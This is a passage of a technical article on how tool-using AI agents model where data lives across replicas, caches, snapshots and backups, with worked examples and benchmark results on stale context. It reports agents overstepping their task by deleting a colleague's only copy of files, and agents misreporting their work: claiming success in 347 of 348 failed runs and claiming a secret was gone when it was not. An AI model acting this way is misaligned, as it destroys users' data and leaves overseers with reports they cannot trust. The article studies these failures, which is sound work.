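# Whether tool-using AI agents correctly model where data lives in distributed systems

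## Copies, caches, replicas and backups: the background

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts on other software through tools, such as a command shell, a database client or a cloud service's interface, and reads the text those tools return. People use such agents to write code, run databases and clean up cloud accounts. The data they work with is seldom in one place. A company's customer records may exist in a main database, in a second database that copies changes from the first, in a fast temporary store in front of both, in last night's backup and in a spreadsheet on somebody's laptop. This is a distributed system, in which several machines hold data and pass changes to one another over a network. The system's topology is where the copies are, which one counts as correct, and how changes pass between them.

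An agent that is wrong about where data is stored can edit a copy that nobody reads, report an address that went out of date a minute ago, or delete the last copy of something because it believes another exists. Describing these mistakes precisely requires a few terms, most of which are long established in database engineering.

### The agent loop

The program that surrounds the model, often called a harness, runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop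 ends when the model answers without requesting a tool call. A single user request can involve hundreds of calls.

The model has access to the disk or the database only through text in its prompt, and each piece of tool output, or tool observation, records the state at the moment the tool ran. In Codex, every new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, unchanged, so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. If a file changes after the agent has read it, the old contents therefore stay in the prompt, and reading the file again only adds a second version further down. Similarly, when the working directory changes, the harness appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message where it was.

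All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call, which Anthropic, in *Context windows*, likens to a "working memory". When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness compacts it, replacing the accumulated messages with a shorter list meant to stand in for them. Compaction can keep a value but remove the command that produced it, along with the command's server name and time. Some agents also carry text between sessions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. The context is therefore another copy of the data, and it can be stale, meaning that it no longer matches what a fresh read of the source would return. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, reports watching context windows fill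 with stale text.

### Authoritative copies, replicas and caches

When two copies disagree, engineers need a rule for which one is right. The usual rule, given by Kleppmann (2017) in *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, is that new data goes first to a "system of record", and if any other store holds a different value, the system of record is correct by definition. Its copy is authoritative even when it is factually wrong, for example because a customer moved house and told nobody.

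A store is also authoritative only for particular types of data, so one company can have several authoritative stores. IBM, in *System of record vs. source of truth*, uses the example of a human-resources system that feeds employee records to every other system that needs them; the same company would keep its customers' addresses somewhere else. A database's role depends on how the application uses it. Kleppmann points out that the same database product can be the system of record in one application and hold derived data (data computed or copied from another store) in another.

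A replica is a copy that the system keeps updated from another copy. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the server that accepts changes is the primary and a server that follows it is a standby. The primary writes every change to a log, and the standby reads the log and repeats the changes in order. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, users can read data on a standby that is open for queries, but they get an error if they try to insert, update or delete rows, or to create or drop a table. If somebody drops a table on the primary, it disappears from the standby too, because the drop is in the log.

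A cache is a temporary copy kept for speed. Like a replica, it can lag behind its source, but it fills differently. A replica normally receives every change to the data it covers, whether or not anyone reads that data. A typical cache starts empty. When an application requests a value the cache lacks, the application reads it from the underlying database, and the cache stores it. Many caches then keep that value for a fixed period, even if the source changes. A stale replica becomes current once it catches up with the log, whereas a stale entry in this kind of cache remains until it expires or somebody clears it. Some products combine features of both, such as Readyset, a commercial cache that updates its stored results from the source database's replication stream.

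Losing either one costs time and no data, provided that the source survives.

### Sync, snapshots and backups

Sync is any process that carries changes between copies, in one direction or both. Replication is sync in one direction. A folder that a laptop shares with a cloud drive usually syncs in both, so a change at either end arrives at the other. Deletions are changes too, and this is where sync parts company with backup, with which people often confuse it because both leave a second copy in a second place. If the laptop breaks, the synced folder in the cloud still has the files. If the user deletes the files by mistake, the sync process deletes them in the cloud as well, perhaps within seconds. (Many cloud drives keep deleted files in a recycle bin for some weeks, which is a small backup attached to a sync service.)

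A backup is a copy kept to restore data after a loss. It is useful because later changes do not reach it, so it is meant to be somewhat out of date, which would be a defect in a replica. The drawback is that it lacks everything written since it was made.

Snapshots are closer to backups than sync is. A snapshot preserves the state of a disk or file system at one moment, and on many systems creating one takes almost no time because the system copies nothing at first. Btrfs, a Linux file system, uses copy-on-write, in which the snapshot and the original initially share all their disk blocks. When a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new version to fresh blocks, and the snapshot still points to the old ones. An unwanted edit or deletion in the original therefore leaves the snapshot intact. However, a bad disk sector under a shared block damages both, which is why the Btrfs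 documentation warns that "a snapshot is not a backup". Btrfs snapshots are also writable by default, so a careless command inside one can change it.

Snapshots and backups work well together. Oracle's *Managing Subvolumes and Snapshots* describes an unmodified snapshot as a stable image from which to make a backup, since it won't change during copying. The copy becomes an independent backup once it is on different hardware and, ideally, under a different account. The word "snapshot" alone is not enough to tell where the data is stored, because some cloud providers use it for a copy that they store apart from the original disk.

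All these cases differ in their failure domains, the sets of things that one fault or command can destroy together. Two servers that share a disk array are in the same failure domain for array faults. According to PostgreSQL's chapter on high availability, both stop working if the array fails. A backup on the same volume as the data likewise shares a failure domain with it. Failure domains depend on the kind of fault, so a copy can be safe from fire but exposed to a mistyped command.

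### Environments and names

Most organisations run their software in at least two environments. The production environment serves real users and holds real data. The staging environment has separate machines and databases, and teams use it to try out changes before release. Staging works best when it closely resembles production, so the two commonly have the same tables and column names, and teams often fill the staging database from an old copy of production data. A query for a customer then returns a plausible row in both. The two databases need not be linked by replication, so a change in one may never appear in the other.

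An agent reaches any of these stores through a name that software must resolve. A relative file path such as `README.md` resolves against the working directory. In one of Bolin's examples, the model issues a command to read `README.md` with the working directory set to `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`. The same command run from another folder would open a different file or none. An absolute path removes that ambiguity but still depends on the machine, since two containers (isolated environments that can run on one computer) can each have their own `/data`, and an administrator can attach a network drive at a path that looks local.

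Databases add steps. A program typically reads a connection string from a configuration file or an environment variable. The string contains a host name, which the network's name service turns into an address. At that address, a server or a proxy that forwards to one of several servers accepts the login, which opens a particular database. A table name such as `customers` refers to particular rows only once that database is open. In a cloud service, the account, the region and sometimes the project also determine which data a name refers to, and the credentials often select the account even when the command doesn't mention it. Changing any of these settings or steps can send an identical query to a different store.

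Some data stores let a client check whether it is connected to a replica. In PostgreSQL 14 and later, the command `SHOW in_hot_standby` reports whether the current session is connected to a standby, but not whether that standby belongs to production or staging.

### One address in five places

In this invented example, a shop's customer moves from Mill Lane to Quay Street, and a clerk changes the address on the primary database at 12:00:00. A PostgreSQL replica on another machine applies every change 8 seconds late. A cache loads its entries from the replica and keeps each one for 300 seconds; it last loaded this customer's entry at 11:58:00. A snapshot from 02:00 is stored on the primary's own disk. A laptop holds a file that somebody exported on Monday, outside any synced folder. Nobody changes the address again. The last column describes a deletion at 12:06:00.

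| Copy | Read at 12:00:05 | Read at 12:06:00 | Effect of deleting the customer's record there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Quay Street | Quay Street | The record is gone; the replica loses it 8 seconds later, and the cache can return it until its entry expires |
| Replica | Mill Lane | Quay Street | None: the server returns an error |
| Cache | Mill Lane | Quay Street | No loss: the next read loads the record again from the replica |
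| Snapshot | Mill Lane | Mill Lane | Live data stays the same; one way back to the 02:00 record is gone |
| Laptop file | Mill Lane | Mill Lane | Only the file changes |

At 12:00:05, four of the five copies return the old address, for different reasons. The replica will have the new address in 3 seconds. The cache entry expires at 12:03:00, and the next read after that fetches Quay Street. The snapshot and the file will change only if somebody writes to them.

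The replica's delay and the cache's delay can add up. Suppose the clerk sees Mill Lane on a screen at 12:00:05 and clears the cache to fix it. The next read goes immediately to the replica, which still has Mill Lane, and the cache stores that address for another 300 seconds, until 12:05:05. Clearing the cache has made the wrong address last about two minutes longer. In the worst case, a read loads the old address just before the replica catches up at 12:00:08, and the cache returns it until 12:05:08, 308 seconds after the change.

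Deleting the record on the primary at 12:06 leaves the snapshot and the laptop file as the only lasting copies. Both contain the old address, Mill Lane, so the shop can restore the customer but not the new address. Deleting the primary's whole disk would destroy the snapshot too, but the replica would keep the new address, Quay Street, because losing a disk adds no entry to the log for the replica to repeat.

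### Replication lag and reading one's own writes

The replica's 8-second delay is its replication lag. Some systems avoid this lag through synchronous replication, which doesn't count a change as committed until the other servers have committed it too, so every write waits for the slowest server. With asynchronous replication, the primary continues without waiting, so the replica can fall behind. *Hot Standby* notes that the same query, run at nearly the same time on the primary and the standby, can then return different results. PostgreSQL calls the standby "eventually consistent" with the primary.

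"Eventually" does not mean within a fixed time. A large data load on the primary produces an equally large stream of log records for the standby to replay. Long queries on the standby can also delay replay, since the next change in the log may remove rows that a query is still reading. An administrator sets how long replay may wait for such queries. According to the manual, a standby that serves long reports can have a limit of many hours or no limit. A lag measured at 8 seconds at noon may therefore be different at one o'clock.

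The most confusing effect of lag falls on whoever made the change. The clerk saves the new address, the page reloads from the replica, and the old address comes back as if the save had failed. The guarantee that rules this out has the name "read your writes". Jepsen's *Read Your Writes*, from a project that tests distributed databases, defines it this way: if a process performs a write and the same process then performs a read, the read must observe the write's effects. In symbols, let *so* be the order of operations within each session, *W* the writes, *R* the reads, and *vis* the relation that holds when a write is visible to a read. The guarantee is then

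so ∩ (W × R) ⊆ vis

or in words, every write that comes before a read in the same session is visible to that read. It covers nobody else. If a colleague of the clerk reads Mill Lane from the replica at 12:00:05, the system has kept its promise.

Applications on PostgreSQL long needed workarounds so that users could see their own writes. *Reading your own writes with WAIT FOR LSN in Postgres 19* lists the usual ones: pause after the write in the hope that the replica catches up, send the user's reads to the primary for a few seconds, or query the replica repeatedly until the change appears. Version 19, released on 19 November 2026, added a command for this (PostgreSQL, 2026). Each position in the primary's log has a log sequence number (LSN). After a write, the application gets the current LSN from the primary, connects to the replica and issues `WAIT FOR LSN` with that number. The command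 returns once the replica has replayed the log to that point. In the example in PostgreSQL's *WAIT FOR*, an application changes the genre of 100 films, obtains the position 0/306EE20 and waits for it on the replica, where a search for the old genre then finds nothing. With a time limit of a tenth of a second, the same wait can fail, and the error message gives the position the replica has reached.

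The application, or the software that manages its connections, has to store the number. An agent that writes through one tool and reads through another gets the guarantee only if something passes the log position from the first tool to the second, or if the database itself makes the read wait. Amazon's Aurora database has a setting that makes a session wait until its own writes have reached the replica it reads from. In *Consistency is the new latency*, AWS recommends this setting for agents.

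`WAIT FOR LSN` compares only log sequence numbers. When a standby takes over as the new primary, the log branches into a new timeline, in which the same numbers can refer to different changes. The command can then report success for a write that the standby never received. According to the manual, the application must check for this.

Waiting for a replica also doesn't help a reader whose query goes to a cache. Readyset's *Read-your-writes* warns that a session that writes a row and immediately reads it back can see the earlier value if the cache answers first. In the shop, a program that waits for the replica gets Quay Street from it at 12:00:08, but one that reads through the cache can still get Mill Lane until 12:03:00.

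## What a correct model of data location consists of

An agent that sets out to correct the shop customer's address acts on some view of the topology, whether or not it ever puts that view into words. This is its location model. The model is correct if it gives the right answers to five questions:

- Which copies of the data exist?
- Which copy is authoritative for this kind of data?
- Which way do changes, including deletions, pass between the copies, and how late do they arrive?
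- What does a given name, such as a path or a table name, resolve to from where the agent is working?
- Which copies share a failure domain, so that one command or fault can destroy them together?

In the shop example, anyone who answers all five questions correctly can work out what each copy will return at 12:00:05 and what data a deletion will destroy.

An agent's model of where data lives needs only as much detail as its task requires. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, an agent about to delete a file has to be right that another copy will survive, but it doesn't need to know exactly which machine holds that copy.

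Models can use tools competently and still get these answers wrong. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and other late-2025 models on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. The test installation had 55 workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which can change other tables when a user changes one. The tool's reply usually omits these side effects. One operation produced 88 recorded changes across four tables. When asked to predict the exact table, column, old value and new value for such changes, every model scored under 30%. In 73.5% of errors, the model confused a readable name, such as a username, with the identifier the database uses. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since few tasks depend on every side effect, but the models also missed whole tables.

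### What counts as evidence of an agent's belief

Smith and colleagues adopt a behavioural definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. This definition avoids most of the dispute over whether a language model can have beliefs, true or false, about a disk. Computer scientists already talk this way about much simpler systems. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) ascribes knowledge to a ten-line program based on the information available to it, without suggesting that it has feelings or self-awareness.

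The behavioural reading could have failed for language models. If a model's answers shifted with every change of wording, no single belief would predict them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they put 16 questions to the model, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision. They then assumed that one number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, their equation was

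logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

where logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). In words, the stronger the belief, the likelier the action, in a fixed relation for each question. They inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

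A single stated probability accounted for more than 90% of this predictive power in the best models. This supports asking an agent, just before it deletes a folder, how likely it is that another copy will survive. However, the experiment covered single decisions without tools, so it doesn't establish that the method works as well two hundred tool calls into a session.

An explanation that the agent gives after a loss is weaker evidence than a prediction it made beforehand, which can be checked against the actual state of the system. After the loss, the agent's context includes the error message and the user's complaint, and it can fit its account to them. A question asked the next day, in a new session, may also elicit a different belief from the one behind the deletion. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece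 of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

Agents' accounts of their own actions can also be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reset its mail program to get rid of a secret and posted the next day that "Nuclear options work", although the email was still on the server. In another case, a researcher trying to extract other people's email accused the same agent of breaching privacy, and the agent apologised. An admission like this may reflect the accusation more than anything the agent believed earlier. Arcuschin and others (2025), cited by Smith and colleagues, found that even the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is not always faithful.

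Asking beforehand also has a drawback, because the question may prompt the agent to check something it would otherwise have ignored. An experimenter can avoid this by copying the run at that point, asking the copy the question, and letting the original continue.

### Four conditions behind the same command

Suppose a designer asks an agent to free up space on her studio's shared drive so her video can finish rendering. The agent runs `rm -r /mnt/renders/2024`, which deletes the only copy of a colleague's folder.

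The agent may have had a false belief, for example that the folder duplicated an archive on another server. If asked beforehand, it would have said that the files would still be in the archive. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) separates two sources of such errors: outdated evidence, as when the archive existed until March, and a premise with no evidence, as when the agent made the archive up. Trying to read the archive again would expose either error, but the agent has an old observation to doubt only in the first case.

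The agent may instead have had no belief about other copies of the files, and just sorted the folders by size and deleted the largest. If someone had asked it in ten copies of this run whether the files existed elsewhere, its answers might have varied, and they would not have predicted the deletion.

An agent can also have a true belief and not use it. Early in the session, the agent read a note saying that the folder was the only copy. Sixty tool calls later, it wrote the command from a list of folder sizes. If asked whether the folder was the only copy, it would have answered correctly, but nothing in the task raised that question.

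*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Agents were given 28 tools with meaningless names and had to learn by trial what each one did. Between tasks, seven of the names rotated among their tools in a single cycle. An agent with a record of the old names could trace this cycle: when a name ran the wrong tool, the agent could look up that tool's old name and try it next. With a complete record, tracing takes at most six extra calls and averages 4.25 per task, or about 17 over the four rotations in an episode. In the episodes it completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 152 actions with rotations and 81 without. It could not always have traced the cycle, because it had successfully called only about 21 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task, which left gaps in its record. Even so, the agents generally searched through the tools instead of using the record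 they had.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale example of the same thing. The researchers let agents use a tool once, then changed a detail of it without telling them. One agent noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field called `duration_minutes`, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

The last possibility is that the agent knew the folder was a colleague's only copy but was willing to exceed its task, and deleted the folder because the video needed the space. A better model of where the data was stored would not have prevented the deletion.

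An observer can't tell from the command alone which of these happened. Smith and colleagues write that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets an observer predict the third. With an animal, an observer can usually guess the desire, such as food, and infer the belief from the action. With a language model, both the belief and the desire are uncertain, so a false belief and an ordinary wish to help explain the deletion about as well as a true belief and a readiness to go too far. An experimenter can narrow this down by stating plainly, next to the request, that the folder is the only copy and then rerunning the task. If the agent now leaves the folder alone, it probably lacked the belief before or failed to use it. If it still deletes the folder, overreach becomes more likely. The result is not conclusive, because models sometimes treat a description of a situation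 as an instruction to play a role in it.

Gupta and colleagues gave agents a log of every change in the database, including the hidden ones. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without breaking a constraint rose from 4% to 30%. Missing information therefore explained a good part of the failures, but 70% of tasks still failed even with the log.

### What each false belief leads to

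False beliefs about location have four main results: futile actions, which cannot achieve their aim because they touch the wrong copy; destructive actions, which lose data or work that the user wanted to keep; stale answers; and false reports of success. The examples in this table are invented.

| Question | False belief | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which copies exist? | The folder has a duplicate in the archive | Deletes the folder | Destructive action: the last copy is gone |
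| Which copy is authoritative? | The exported file on the laptop is the customer's record | Corrects the address in the file | Futile action, then a false report of success |
| Which way do changes pass? | Deletions in a synced folder stay on this laptop | Deletes files to free space | Destructive action: the cloud copies go too |
| How late do changes arrive? | The replica already has the new address | Answers from the replica | Stale answer |
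| What does the name resolve to? | The connection opens staging, but it opens production | Drops a table to reset a test | Destructive action |
| What does the name resolve to? | The connection opens production, but it opens staging | Repairs a customer's order | Futile action, then a false report of success |
| What shares a failure domain? | The snapshot will survive the loss of the disk | Deletes the disk | Destructive action: data and snapshot both go |

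The effect of a mistaken belief depends on what the agent does with it. An agent that mistakes a lagging replica for an up-to-date copy gives a stale answer when asked to report an address, but when asked to remove customers with no recent orders, it can delete someone who ordered a moment ago.

An agent can give a stale answer without reading from a replica, because its own context can hold outdated data. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads in a configuration file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. The threshold then drops to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When the user asks about an order of 60, the agent relies on the old threshold and says the order doesn't qualify.

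False reports of success are common when a tool's reply gives no sign of trouble. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a calendar service renamed its participants field from `attendees` to `guests`. When agents used the old name, the service replied that it had accepted the request but stored an event with no participants. Across their tests with complete documentation, agents told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. These errors concerned a tool's interface rather than the location of data, but an agent that edits the wrong copy makes the same final mistake of treating an accepted request as proof of what the user's data now contains.

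### Identical observations, different topologies

Better reasoning won't always give an agent the right model of where data lives, because its observations sometimes fit more than one model. Suppose a server has two folders, `/srv/photos` and `/mnt/photos`, and the user asks an agent to delete the duplicate. The agent checks both and finds the same 4,000 file names, sizes and checksums (short codes computed from the files' contents). It would find the same thing whether the folders held separate copies or were two paths to the same files.

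1. Two topologies can return identical observations up to a given moment. The folders may be separate copies on two disks, or they may be one folder that an administrator has attached at two paths. The listings and checksums are the same either way.
2. The right action differs between the topologies. With two copies, the agent should delete one. With a single folder, deleting the files at either path destroys them all.
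3. What the agent does depends only on its observations and on things that are the same in both cases, such as its instructions and the model itself.

The agent therefore behaves the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them. This argument is a standard form of proof in distributed computing. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) states that a process that cannot tell two possible worlds apart "returns the same output in both".

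Random sampling doesn't help. If the agent deletes with probability *q*, then *q* is the same in both topologies. Its error rate is 1 − *q* where it should delete and *q* where it should not. The two rates add to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

Moses gives the general principle that if φ is a necessary condition for an action, then the agent knowing φ is also a necessary condition. The agent knows φ, written *K*φ, if φ is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from its own. In one of his examples, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and must refuse her because it cannot distinguish her from a customer with an empty account. In the photo example, φ is "another copy will survive".

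In another of his examples, an agent has to print the largest number held anywhere in a network. Even after getting the number from every machine it has heard of, it may not know the answer, because there could be another machine. An agent that has found three copies of a database has the same problem if it has to update every copy, because there could be a fourth.

An agent can distinguish the topologies by checking something that would differ between them. On Linux, the `stat` command prints a file's device number and inode number, which together identify it on that machine. If a photo has the same pair of numbers at both paths, it is one file, and the agent should leave it alone. If no such command is available, the agent can ask the user. Researchers can build such pairs of topologies to test agents.

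Documentation and general knowledge may usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. Documentation does this if it is correct, it covers the point and the agent reads it, because it is then another observation that differs between the two cases. Results from Xu and colleagues show how much these conditions matter. When the documentation contained the answer and an instruction to read it appeared next to the request, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 99% of tasks. They succeeded in only 29% when the same instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context, compared with 46% when there was no instruction. When the documentation left out the answer, every agent searched it as instructed, and success was 25%, compared with 23% without the instruction.

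An agent can use general knowledge to judge which of the two cases is more likely, but not to tell which one it faces. Duplicate folders may usually be real duplicates, and a database called `staging` is usually a staging database. Agents rely heavily on such cues. The models that Toh and colleagues tested completed 93% of episodes on average with ordinary tool names and 32% with meaningless ones, though three of the strongest still completed every episode with meaningless names. How often a default assumption works depends on how often systems match it. In the calendar tests, agents with no experience of a service succeeded every time if it numbered January as month 1, but in only 40% of runs if it numbered January as month 0. An agent can use general knowledge to estimate its chance of being wrong and weigh that against the effort of checking.

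### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the intended action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. An agent that acts without checking has an expected loss of *pL*. An agent that checks first pays *c* every time and, if it can drop a wrong action at no further cost, loses nothing else. It should therefore check when

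*pL* > *c*.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the two photo folders are the same folder, that replacing the photos would take 40 hours, and that checking takes a minute. Then *pL* is 0.02 × 2,400 = 48 minutes, so the agent should check. Checking would be worthwhile at any *p* above 1/2,400, or about 0.04%. If the agent is only reporting how many photos there are, and a wrong number would waste five minutes of someone's time, the same 2% chance of error gives a *pL* of 0.1 minutes, so the agent should answer without checking. Checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above 20%.

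The measurements by Xu and colleagues give a rough estimate of when reading back a stored result is worth the extra model calls. After a silent change, agents instructed to do this succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 46% without the instruction. They used 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was still valid. If agents that don't check also use 2.9 calls, checking adds 3.6 calls and raises success by 45 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if avoiding a failure is worth more than 3.6/0.45 = 8 calls. If only one task in ten follows a silent change and checking adds as many calls to the other nine, the threshold rises to 80 calls.

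Real checks make mistakes. Let *s* be the chance that a check reveals a problem that exists, *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary question to the user. The agent should now check when

*psL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fF*.

For the photo folders, take *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and *F* = 10 minutes. The left side is 38.4 minutes and the right side about 1.5, so the check is still well worth making. A clean result no longer settles the matter, however. The chance that the folders are one after a clean result is

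*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] = 0.004/0.935 ≈ 0.43%.

The remaining expected loss is about 10 minutes, so a second check that takes one minute is worthwhile if it can catch what the first one missed. Running `stat` again would add nothing. If its numbers are identical for two paths, both lead to one file, but different numbers don't prove that there are two files, because a network drive attached twice can show different device numbers for the same file. Asking the administrator could help because it draws on separate information.

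The rule also depends on a sensible estimate of *p*, which agents often lack. In the tests of silent changes, at most 6% of agents with earlier experience looked at the documentation before their first write, whether that experience was valid or out of date. In both cases, they behaved as if *p* were close to zero. Organisations that run agents can avoid relying on their estimates by requiring a check wherever *L* is large, such as before any irreversible deletion.

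A check has no value when *s* is zero. This happens when the agent checks against the same copy that caused the mistake, for instance by rereading an address from the cache.

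## Stale reads from caches, replicas and the agent's own context

Suppose a shop's customer has just changed their address from Mill Lane to Quay Street, and an agent has to print a shipping label. The agent can end up with the old address in four ways. It may query a replica that hasn't received the update, or read a cache entry that hasn't expired. It may rely on a note from an earlier session. Or it may use the customer's record that it read twenty tool calls ago, before the change, and that is still in its context.

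The agent makes the first two errors despite rereading the data, and the last two because it doesn't reread it. A fresh read from the primary corrects all four, but the agent may not realise it needs one, because the text looks the same whether it is a second or a month old. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, warns that stale memory can override a fresh observation "because nothing marks it as expired".

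### When an observation counts as stale

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* gives a formal definition. Let *C*ⱼ be the text the model can see before step *j*, let *R* be something outside the agent that can change, such as a file, and let *o*ᵢ be the observation the agent got by reading *R* at an earlier step *i*. Then

stale(*o*ᵢ, *j*) ⟺ *o*ᵢ ∈ *C*ⱼ and *o*ᵢ ≠ readⱼ(*R*)

In the free-shipping example, *o*ᵢ is the threshold of 100, which is still in the context, and readⱼ(*R*) is 50. The stale observation causes a failure only if the agent treats 100 as current.

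The definition judges staleness against the store the agent read from. An agent that gets Mill Lane from the replica at 12:00:05 has a wrong address, but its observation isn't stale yet, because the replica would still return Mill Lane. It becomes stale at 12:00:08, when the replica catches up. Software that compares the context with that store can therefore detect old text in the context, but it can't detect that the store itself is behind.

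### Forty files that changed after the agent read them

The same researchers tested how often agents reuse old observations. They took 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, and saved the documents as files. In each task they altered at least one sentence that the answer depended on, for example by changing a name, a date or a number. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence into its context, the test program restored the original file. They then graded the agent's answer against the original documents.

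The agent could search, list and read the files, and submit an answer. It had no shell, so it couldn't inspect the files in other ways. If it tried to answer before reading every altered file, the program restored the remaining ones first.

The researchers compared four ways of running the agent. The first gave it no help. The second added an alert to the next tool output that the file at a certain path had been modified. The third gave the agent a tool that showed the original and modified lines side by side, and the program rejected any answer until the agent had viewed an up-to-date comparison. The fourth used Concord, the researchers' own system, which corrects the old text in the agent's context. The researchers also ran the agent on unmodified files. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

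| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Comparison (diff) tool | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Files never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files stayed the same, so the questions weren't too hard. But the failures without help are weak evidence of poor judgement, because the agent had no sign that anything had changed and would have had to reread every file just before answering to catch a change. Some of the unaided successes may come from training, since HotpotQA uses Wikipedia articles and a model may already know the real answer.

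The comparison tool doesn't test judgement either, because the program forced the agent to use it. Only the alert tests whether an agent acts on a warning it is free to ignore. Across the three models, the alert raised the number of correct answers from 59 to 80 out of 120. It gave the file's path but not its new contents, so the agent had to read the file again to see them. With GLM 5.2, the agent reread the file in 18 runs and answered correctly in 17 of them. It answered correctly in only 6 of the 22 runs in which it didn't reread the file. In 14 of those 22, the alert arrived only as the agent was trying to answer.

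Agents can also keep using old information after more direct signs of change. In tests by Toh and colleagues, where tool names rotated between tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 calls per task with names that no longer worked as before, Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Some of these calls are unavoidable, since an agent may need one failure to learn that a name has changed. A persistent memory reduced them for Qwen and Gemini, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 2.76 with memory and 2.38 without it. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change mid-task, describes agents that kept retrying a blocked route with nearly the same tool call and didn't check what had happened.

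An interruption may help an agent even if it contains no new information. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reports a test in which agents worked from observations that were two steps out of date. After four actions, the harness gave them either a full refresh or an empty one with the content removed. On 65 tasks, the full refresh raised success by 13.85 percentage points (a net gain of nine tasks) and the empty refresh by 10.77 points (seven tasks). The 95% interval for the difference between the two refreshes runs from −4.62 to 10.77 points, so the new content may have added nothing.

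That explanation fits the Concord results less well. An alert without the new contents, which is similar to an empty refresh, recovered a net 21 of the 61 answers that the unaided agents got wrong, while Concord recovered all 61. The answer in those tasks depended on one altered fact, which the agent couldn't correct just by pausing.

### How Concord corrects the context

Concord works in three steps. First, it registers each tool observation as it enters the context, recording its source file, the lines the agent read, a checksum of the file and the observation's position in the conversation. It keeps a two-way index between files and observations, so it can find every observation that came from a given file.

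The second step is invalidation. When a write changes a file's checksum, Concord looks up the observations from that file and checks whether the edited lines overlap the lines the agent read. An edit elsewhere in the file leaves the observation valid.

Finally, Concord repairs the observations that the edit affected. If the edit is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context with the new text. An edit counts as small if the passage has the same number of tokens and no more than a fifth of them have changed (two changed tokens are always allowed), or if the old and new passages score at least 0.78 on a similarity measure. For a larger edit, Concord leaves the old text out of later prompts and adds a notice that forces the agent to reread the file. In the free-shipping example, the earlier tool output would now contain 50 instead of 100, and the agent wouldn't have to notice the change.

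Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the comparison tool. However, token counts don't show how much of the prompt a provider has to process again. Editing an early message prevents the provider from reusing its earlier computation for anything after the edit.

The perfect score holds only for changes that Concord can detect. The prototype monitors a single patching tool, so it would miss a colleague's edits in a text editor. For a database, Concord would need change notifications or repeated polling, and polling can miss quick changes. The test was also small. Even 40 successes in 40 independent tasks are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The test covered only local files, with no other agents at work.

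Concord also does not update the agent's own conclusions. If the agent has already written "this order does not qualify", Concord changes the threshold that appears above that sentence but leaves the sentence as it is.

### Memories that later events invalidate

An agent's notes from earlier sessions are harder to correct, because they often become wrong without any particular edit. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, then months later asks how to recover from a broken leg, without mentioning cycling. An assistant that remembers both conversations should stop planning bicycle commutes.

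STALE has 400 such scenarios, spread through conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the old and new remarks concern the same fact: a user living in Seattle later sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the leg and the commute. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200:

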